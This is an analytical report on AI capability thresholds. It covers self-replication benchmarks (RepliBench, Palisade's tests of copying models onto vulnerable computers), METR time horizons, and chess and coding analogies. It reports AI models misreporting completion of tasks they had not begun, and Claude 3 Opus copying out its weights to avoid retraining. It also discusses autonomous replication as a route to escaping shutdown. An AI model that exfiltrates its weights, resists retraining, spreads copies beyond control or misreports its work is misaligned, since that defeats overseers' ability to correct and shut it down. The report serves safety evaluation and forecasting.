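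A rating with only a few levels changes in jumps, however steadily the models improve. This jump had practical consequences because it triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI announced that the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. Applying the stricter treatment whenever a level cannot be ruled out is cautious, since it takes effect before anyone has demonstrated the ability.

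Outside evaluators had less time. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Thesis9 dates OpenAI's safety report on the finished model to November 17. AISI published its results two weeks later.

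## Self-replication tests, from component skills to whole copies

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers without human help, so that the copies can do the same. It matters for a takeover because the simplest response to a dangerous model is to shut it down, which is harder if somebody has to find and disable every copy on computers around the world. The harm would depend on what the copies did. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which introduces a set of tests for this ability, mentions possibilities from a nuisance like a malicious spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

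Like an attack on a cyber range, self-replication is a task made up of linked steps. Researchers first tested its parts separately, and scores rose fairly gradually from 2023 to 2025. When another group tested a whole sequence in 2026, success rates rose much more abruptly from one model to the next.

### Testing the components

AISI built RepliBench by working backwards. It listed what a successful replication would require, then what each of those things would require, until it reached skills it could test. Four abilities stand at the top of the list:

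- obtaining the model's weights, another word for its parameters
- obtaining money or computing power
- getting a copy to run on new computers
- persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark, published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in its diagram but 65 in its text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven models tested, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Palisade Research. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

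This is a lenient standard, because a model can meet it by succeeding on about 7% of individual attempts. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. Models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to obtain weights protected by realistic security. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, since AISI saw some models notice they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, and others report finishing tasks they had not begun.

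According to AISI, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, which gives a developer some evidence that the model is safe in this respect. But a perfect score would not prove that a model can replicate, because it may still fail to combine the tasks.

Failing a component test is strong evidence that a model cannot replicate itself only if the model has no way around that component. A model that fails an identity check may be unable to buy computing power openly, but it would not need to if it could break into other people's computers or find a human helper.

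### Multiplying the parts

Suppose that replication has four independent components. Their success rates multiply, like those of the digits in a long sum:

| Success on each component | Success on all four |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

From the first row to the last, success on each component a little more than doubles, while success on the whole task rises about 26-fold.

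The components need not improve together. In the next example, three of them are already at 95% and only the fourth changes:

| Success on the fourth component | Average of the four | Success on all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 4% |
| 50% | 84% | 43% |
| 90% | 94% | 77% |

The chance of completing the whole task can't exceed the chance of completing its weakest component. While the fourth component is at 5%, perfecting the other three would raise overall success only from 4% to 5%. Once the fourth improves, overall success rises almost as fast. The average component score, which was already good, rises only slightly.

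Retries also make a large difference, and AISI's standard of one success in ten attempts allows them. If a model succeeds at each of four components 6.7% of the time and gets one attempt at each, it completes the whole task about once in 50,000 tries. If it can try each component up to ten times before moving on, it completes the task about 6% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption when researchers test components separately. If a model succeeds 70% of the time on each of four components, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on whether the failures fall in the same runs. Researchers don't need this assumption if they follow complete runs and calculate each stage's success rate only from the runs that reached it, because those rates multiply to give the exact overall rate. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment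 with three stages measured this way. The agent's success rates were about 80%, 53% and 88%, which gives about 37% overall.

### The trend from 2023 to 2025

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tracked 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The log-odds of success therefore rose by at least 3.3 in a little over two years, or roughly 0.12 a month. That is about a quarter of the pace in the earlier worked example.

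The average combines very uneven skills. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at getting copies to run and keeping them running. Suppose a model scores 95% on two components and 25% on the other two. Its average is 60%, but under the independence assumption it would complete all four only 6% of the time. If its two weak scores rose to 75%, its average would be 85% and it would complete all four about half the time.

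AISI considered models unlikely to replicate in the real world, where they would have to carry out several actions in sequence undetected. It had tested only simplified versions of the separate tasks, so it could not tell from its data how close any model was to completing the sequence.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

Air and colleagues gave models a single task that ended only when a working copy of a language model was answering requests on another computer, which the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. They ran it on three generations of Claude and three of GPT:

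| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
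| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The models copied an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers. The researchers had supplied Qwen's files. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 could escape from Anthropic. Air and colleagues treat it as a guide to what open models might do once they are equally skilled.

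Among open models in the same study, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 (33%), again excluding refusals. In these runs, two agents shared the work and used different software, so the results are only roughly comparable with those for Claude and GPT.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, but it matters a lot for GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs. With so few runs, the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could easily be chance, since their 95% intervals are about 2% to 18% and 8% to 31%. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 65% to 90%, well above both. GPT-5.1's 85 failures make a true success rate above 4% unlikely, so the rise to 33% four months later is also real.

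### One obstacle at a time

Air and colleagues recorded which of eight milestones each run reached. Here each stage counts only the runs that had completed the one before:

| Stage | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled the target computer | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Got the model's files onto it | 8 of 36 (22%) | 32 of 37 (86%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Started the copy | 4 of 8 (50%) | 26 of 32 (81%) | 34 of 35 (97%) |
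| Got answers from the copy | 2 of 4 (50%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Average milestones reached, out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The average number of milestones rose quite evenly, by 1.3 and then 0.9, while the success rate went from 6% to 16% to 81%. None of the three models had difficulty breaking in, but Opus 4 usually failed to move the files. Opus 4.5 usually moved them, but its overall success rate rose little because it then failed at the last stage three times out of four.

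Most of the jump to Opus 4.6 came from the last stage. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 there and improved at nothing else, its overall success rate would have been about 60%. If Opus 4.6 had improved at everything except the last stage, its rate would have been 22%. In log-odds, success at that stage rose by about 3 units in three months, twice the pace of the worked example. A steep success curve is therefore only part of the explanation, because the model also became much better at the last stage itself.

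Partial credit would have given a useful warning. Opus 4 started a copy in 11% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in 70%, so anyone with both results could have seen that one obstacle remained. They could not have predicted when a model would overcome it, because Opus 4 had reached the last stage only four times. The warning was visible only in retrospect, since Air and colleagues added the older models for comparison with the newest ones.

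Some obstacles may come more from the test than from the models. Runs that failed after the first agent had handed over to the second usually failed because the agent reached its text limit or the transfer timed out. A better setup might prevent such failures without any improvement in the model, so success rates could jump between two tests of the same model.

### When copies make copies

A working copy is a greater concern if it can make another, so Air and colleagues had copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack new targets, each with a different weakness. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets differed, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies on computers in different countries, with no human help after the first instruction.

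Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many successors each copy leaves before somebody shuts it down. Suppose each copy can make ten independent attempts to replicate. At a 6% success rate, it leaves 0.6 successors on average, and the population dies out. At 16%, it leaves 1.6, and after five generations there are about ten copies for each original. At 81%, there are about 35,000. The threshold is 10%, where each copy leaves one successor on average, so a modest improvement around that point can decide whether the copies spread.

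Defenders can raise this threshold by reducing the number of attempts each copy gets. If they stopped every copy after one attempt, even an 81% success rate would be too low to sustain the population.

### Surviving outside a test

Each of Palisade's targets had a single, fairly simple weakness and none of the defenses a real company would normally have. Each also had the specialized chips needed to run a large model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues told the agent where the target was, so they did not test whether it could find computers that are both suitable and vulnerable. They think finding such computers is probably the main obstacle in the real world.

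A frontier model acting on its own would first have to obtain its own weights, and might need far more hardware than the copies in the test. The test also didn't involve earning money or hiding from defenders for weeks. RepliBench includes these abilities, and persistence was one of the weakest in AISI's 2025 results. However, Air and colleagues point out that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company needs ten days to detect an intrusion.

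Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic on whether models could replicate on ordinary devices, without specialized chips. They estimate that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap household electronics. Such a population would grow slowly, taking days to double, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

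Their results also show that models could do individual steps before they could complete the whole sequence. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from China, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test, as did stronger models. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *Claude团队又搞事*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other.

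Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. In May, Qwen3.6-27B had already completed Palisade's sequence in a third of its attempts, but on a computer well suited to running it. Unfamiliar hardware requires an additional skill, so a model can be good enough for one version of the task but not the other.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the model in control was running elsewhere. This is correct under a strict definition of self-replication. The same objection applies to Palisade's Claude and GPT results, but not to the Qwen models,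 which copied their own weights.

All these tests measure what a model can do when instructed. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it copied them out in 0.5% of trials.

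### Replication in developers' policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, the October 2024 version made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy covers chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, and automated AI research. Anthropic's record of later changes, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, does not mention restoring replication.

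Anthropic's early tests for autonomy used component tasks. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on an online forum, quotes the company's warning line as 50% success across five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The line was meant to give early warning, and a model could cross it long before it could complete a whole replication.

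In its October 2024 update, Anthropic also conceded that it could not confidently predict how large a safety margin it needed between tests. It considered the risk minimal then because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In Palisade's test, success rose from 16% to 81% between two Claude models released about three months apart, so testing every six months could have missed the whole rise. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months.

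OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists autonomous replication as a research category, an area that could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI is still developing tests for these categories. The "High" and "Critical" levels described earlier apply to tracked categories, so the ability to replicate does not trigger safeguards by itself.

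OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to making self-replication a threshold. The highest of its three levels for loss of control includes, as an example, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But that level also describes a model better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and a model could copy itself between poorly defended computers well before reaching that level. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory. Like AISI, it says that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a passing score does not establish that it has.

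The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that a developer cannot rely on defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. OpenAI's existing tracking of hacking ability might not catch a model that can replicate. A model able to break into well-protected computers would trigger safeguards, but a model might be able to spread through cheap household devices, which are rarely well protected, without coming near the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

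## Long tasks and the reliability they require

In Palisade's replication test, agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to another computer. A takeover would probably involve projects lasting weeks or months, and an AI system might not get a second chance at some of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. That length has grown exponentially at a fairly steady rate, but METR's main measure requires success only half the time.

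### Measuring tasks by human working time

A model's 50% time horizon is like AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks, except that the required success rate is 50% instead of 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
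2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time the agent takes does not enter the formula. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 40 hours.

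The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Each task must be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Length is a useful measure of difficulty because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision of its task set, puts the newer pace at a doubling every three to four months, or about tenfold a year.

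Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose ability improved at a constant pace would go from 3 to 30 minutes very quickly.

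### When the tasks ran out

METR can measure a horizon only if it has tasks that the best models sometimes fail. By May 2026 it had too few of these, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. That month it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

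At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are almost ten months of progress apart. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error. But there are only five tasks at the top of the range, so one faulty task changes the score there by 20 percentage points. If a model solved all five, METR would have no basis for an upper limit on its horizon.

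The problem had been building for months. A commenter in the forum discussion *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but had affected older models less.

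Harder tasks take a long time to make, partly because people have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer programming tasks, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

METR published results from a new set of tasks on November 20, just over six months after the warning. At the pace it reported then, horizons had more than tripled since the warning. The trend had continued, but for half a year the chart could not have reliably shown whether it was continuing. More frequent model releases would not have helped, because METR was short of tasks.

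### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended.

The news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, so the lengths of these tasks are less certain than those of the shorter ones.

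Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have made some progress on the design task. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". But two labels are too few to tell whether design quality rose gradually or suddenly. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

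The difference may come from training, which can use automatic checks on answers in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether it was good. A model attempting something dangerous would need both kinds of skill. It would quickly be clear whether the model had broken into a computer, but it might not be clear whether it had chosen the right moment to act.

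METR previously found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from different starting levels. If judgment follows that pattern, a horizon ten times shorter than coding's would put it about 12 months behind. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the gap will widen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) sees such a widening gap between projections based on METR's data and models' performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

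### Why 50% may be too low a standard

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people need AI systems they can rely on, and that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability. Software that fails half the time is of little use for work that is hard to check or impossible to redo. A 50% success rate is also of little use to an AI system that would be caught and shut down after one failed attempt.

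METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The results would also depend more on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes without a failure. If faults made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model could not score above 99%.

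METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in much the same way, since the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. If METR is right, high reliability on long tasks will arrive later than occasional success, but people can estimate when.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for such estimates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task contains. If it gets through a task of length h half the time, it gets through one twice as long a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. In general,

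S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Radioactive decay follows the same law, with h as the half-life. It is also the p^L formula from the arithmetic dispute, with minutes in place of digits.

To find the horizon for any success rate s, one solves the equation for t:

t = h × log₂(1/s)

For s = 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one 69th of the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a work week, the formula gives these results:

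| Required success rate | Longest task at that rate | Time until the horizon at that rate reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | Already reached |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 95% | 3 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 months |

The last column assumes that all the horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Raising the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to 40 hours would take about six doublings, or 22 months.

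The formula also shows how the chance of completing one particular 40-hour task would change over time:

| Months from the 50% mark | 50% horizon | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| −11 | 5 hours | 0.4% |
| −7 | 10 hours | 6% |
| −4 | 20 hours | 25% |
| 0 | 40 hours | 50% |
| +4 | 80 hours | 71% |
| +7 | 160 hours | 84% |
| +14 | 640 hours | 96% |
| +22 | 2,560 hours | 99% |

Success rises from 0.4% to 25% in about seven months, then takes another 18 months to reach 96%. The rise in the report's earlier worked example was symmetric around 50%, but here reliability takes much longer to reach than the first successes. An AI system that could keep retrying might become dangerous with little notice, while one that had to succeed the first time would take much longer, and people could observe many partial failures before then.

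### Testing the model

Ord's model predicts that the 50% horizon will be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In METR's data, the ratio for Mythos Preview was roughly 5.6, so its success rate fell more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts.

A higher ratio means high reliability takes longer to reach. With β set to match a ratio of 5.6, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of 8 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Reaching a 99% horizon of 40 hours would then take about 30 months instead of 22.

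The ratio is a weak test, however. METR (2026) notes that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so it cannot match the top and bottom of the data separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore have a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at anything. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. An error of that size would move a crossing date by about a year.

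The second prediction is that tasks of the same length are equally difficult, so that failures are a matter of luck. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, contradict this. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks, but METR saw this on about two thirds of them.

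A 50% success rate therefore reflects a mix of tasks that a model can do fairly dependably and tasks that it cannot do at all. This could also explain the high ratio, because there are some short tasks the model cannot do, and these lower its success rate at short lengths.

It also changes what retries can achieve. If every attempt had a 50% chance, ten attempts would almost certainly include a success. With GPT-5's pattern, all ten attempts would fail on nearly a third of the tasks. But a model might be able to complete a particular long and dangerous task at the first attempt well before its 99% horizon reached that length. Six successes out of six do not prove this, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

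Success on individual tasks also rises faster than the average. With the slope that matches Mythos Preview and a doubling time of 3.6 months, average success on tasks near the horizon rises by about 4 percentage points a month. If a third of those tasks have mixed results at any time, a typical task spends eight or nine months in that state before models can do it consistently. The average takes more than two years to climb from 10% to 90%. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different models.

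### Small gains on each step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied why models fail at long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their starting point is Ord's arithmetic applied to steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time |
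|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length, although the last three rows would look almost the same on a chart of single-step accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues separated carrying out a plan from devising one by giving models everything they needed to know. The models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on each turn they had to look up the numbers for certain words and add them to a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

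Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when the conversation already contained some. The researchers showed this by inserting errors into the record of earlier turns. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided the problem. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

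If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the failure rate rises during a task, and the 50% horizon should be less than 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In METR's data, it is more than 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Differences in difficulty between METR's tasks probably matter more than compounding mistakes.

The formula also leaves out repairs, although agents can often fix their own mistakes when programming. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of them. Only 0.1% of steps then end in failure, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps. If a new training method raised the share of repaired mistakes to 99%, the model could complete 6,931 steps with the same chance of success. That tenfold gain would take a year at the current pace. Better error checking could therefore lengthen the horizon abruptly, even if accuracy on single steps hardly changed.

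### When a model will cross a given length

A developer that sets a threshold at a particular task length needs to know the level of the horizon as well as its growth rate. METR's data give the growth rate more precisely than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, reexamined the human times on which the horizons depend. METR's analysis treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates.

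The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With an estimate of 40 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the crossing date by about four months either way. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have moved the date by more than eight months. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which moves the date one to two months earlier.

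These figures depend on the trend continuing. Several curves fit METR's past data equally well but give different forecasts, including on whether growth is faster than exponential. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the estimated doubling time.

The date at which AI crosses a task-length threshold depends more on the required reliability than on the error in the human times. In Ord's model, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays the crossing by 22 months, compared with about four months for the error in the level of the human times. A policy that specifies a task length but no success rate therefore leaves most of the timing undecided.

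The measurement error still matters for safety margins. Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place before a model reaches a 50% horizon of 40 hours, tests every three months, and needs three months to respond. With exact measurements, it would have to start responding when the measured horizon reached about 13 hours. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, it would have to start at about five and a half hours.

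## Chess engines and coding agents, where steady gains changed outcomes

In a contest, the opponent's ability sets the capability threshold. A chess program starts to beat a player once it plays better than that player, and a company has a reason to replace workers with software once the software does the job better or more cheaply. A machine can therefore improve for decades with little effect on the people it competes with, then displace them within a few years.

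### Horses, chess and one office job

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, makes this argument with three examples in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025.

According to Jones, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, but had no effect on horses for the first 120. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared, though at 20% a decade engines would have improved by only 44% in that time.

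The example simplifies the history. Tractors and trucks used internal combustion engines, a different technology from steam, and they needed fuel and roads. Horses live for decades, and a farmer who bought a tractor might have kept his horses. The number of horses is therefore a poor guide to how quickly engines became the better choice.

According to Jones, chess programs have gained about 50 rating points a year since 1985. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later.

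The last example is Jones's own job. In 2024, Jones and other long-serving employees answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later staff were getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, so people were also asking it things they had never asked a colleague. This is one person's account of one workplace, where change could happen quickly because new hires only had to ask Claude instead.

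### Ten years or fifteen

The chess claim is the easiest to check. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation with different units.

A program with an expected score of 10% is rated 382 points below its opponent, and one with an expected score of 90% is rated 382 points above. Going from 10% to 90% therefore requires a gain of about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years the program would gain 500 points, enough to go from 10% to 66%.

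The actual ratings were less regular than that. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published a rating list. The research group AI Impacts analyzed the list up to 2018. The table uses the list's year-end leaders to calculate expected scores for two players, a grandmaster rated 2500 and someone with Garry Kasparov's record rating of 2851:

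| Year | Best program's rating | Expected score of a player rated 2500 | Expected score of a player rated 2851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 89% | 98% |
| 1998 | 2460 | 56% | 90% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 35% | 80% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 9% | 43% |
| 2008 | 3238 | 1% | 10% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 2% | 10% |

The change took about 16 years for the grandmaster and was more than half complete by 2000, the start of Jones's decade. It took ten years for a player of Kasparov's strength, from 1998 to 2008. Jones's ten-year figure therefore fits the very best players, though two years earlier than his talk says, but it doesn't fit grandmasters in general.

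Programs gained 778 points in the decade from 1998, more than the formula suggests. Of those, 303 came between the 2007 and 2008 lists, which would have cut the expected score of a player rated 2851 against the leading program from 38% to 10%. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes this as a jump of about four years' progress in an otherwise very regular trend. The jump occurred because a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list just as the association moved some programs to faster computers. The average program gained 120 points at the same time, probably because of the hardware. The leader's rating then hardly changed until 2012.

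These scores are calculated, and the association last calibrated its ratings against human players in 2000. Results of matches between champions and programs are roughly consistent with them. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 in 2002 with Deep Fritz 7, which led the list that year with 2759 points. In 2006 he lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also gives 2006 as the year machines overtook the best human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it was a specially built machine, and winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Anyone worried about cheap programs overtaking champions would still have had nine years' warning from Deep Blue's win.

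The change also looks more sudden for a single player than across the range of human skill. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to progress from a human beginner's level, a rating of around 800 in 1957, to beyond Kasparov's. Each player went from usually beating programs to usually losing to them in 10 to 16 years, but this happened decades apart for players of different strengths.

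### Stronger opponents and longer matches

Outcomes depend on progress relative to the opponent, who may improve too. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague matched equal numbers of people and programs every year from 1986 to 1997. The leading program on the Swedish list gained about 590 rating points in that time, but the programs' share of the tournament points rose only from 46% to 51%, largely because masters and grandmasters joined the human players, who had been mostly local. Similarly, an AI system that gets better at breaking into networks gains little if defenders improve just as fast.

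A long contest makes the change more abrupt. Going from a 40% to a 60% chance of winning a game takes 141 points, or just under three years at the pace Jones gives. If there are no draws and the games are independent, the chance of winning a match changes by much more:

| Length of match | At 40% per game | At 60% per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game | 40% | 60% |
| 11 games | 25% | 75% |
| 101 games | 2% | 98% |

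A small advantage therefore decides a conflict that consists of many similar rounds, if the side that wins most of them wins overall. The advantage matters much less if one early loss can end the conflict.

### Did coding agents cross a threshold in 2025?

A popular account of 2025 describes a similar crossing in programming. Coding agents were somewhat useful in February, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7, and had transformed the work by November, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. On this account, there was no breakthrough between the two models, and agents gradually improved until they were reliable enough that handing them a whole task saved time.

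METR had published a test of the earlier tools in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to a blog post by Dubach, the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

The result fits the popular account, since the trial came before the supposed crossing. But it also weakens the main evidence for the crossing, which is developers' own impressions. If developers could misjudge AI's effect by 39 percentage points, their sudden enthusiasm in late 2025 does not show that their productivity changed as suddenly.

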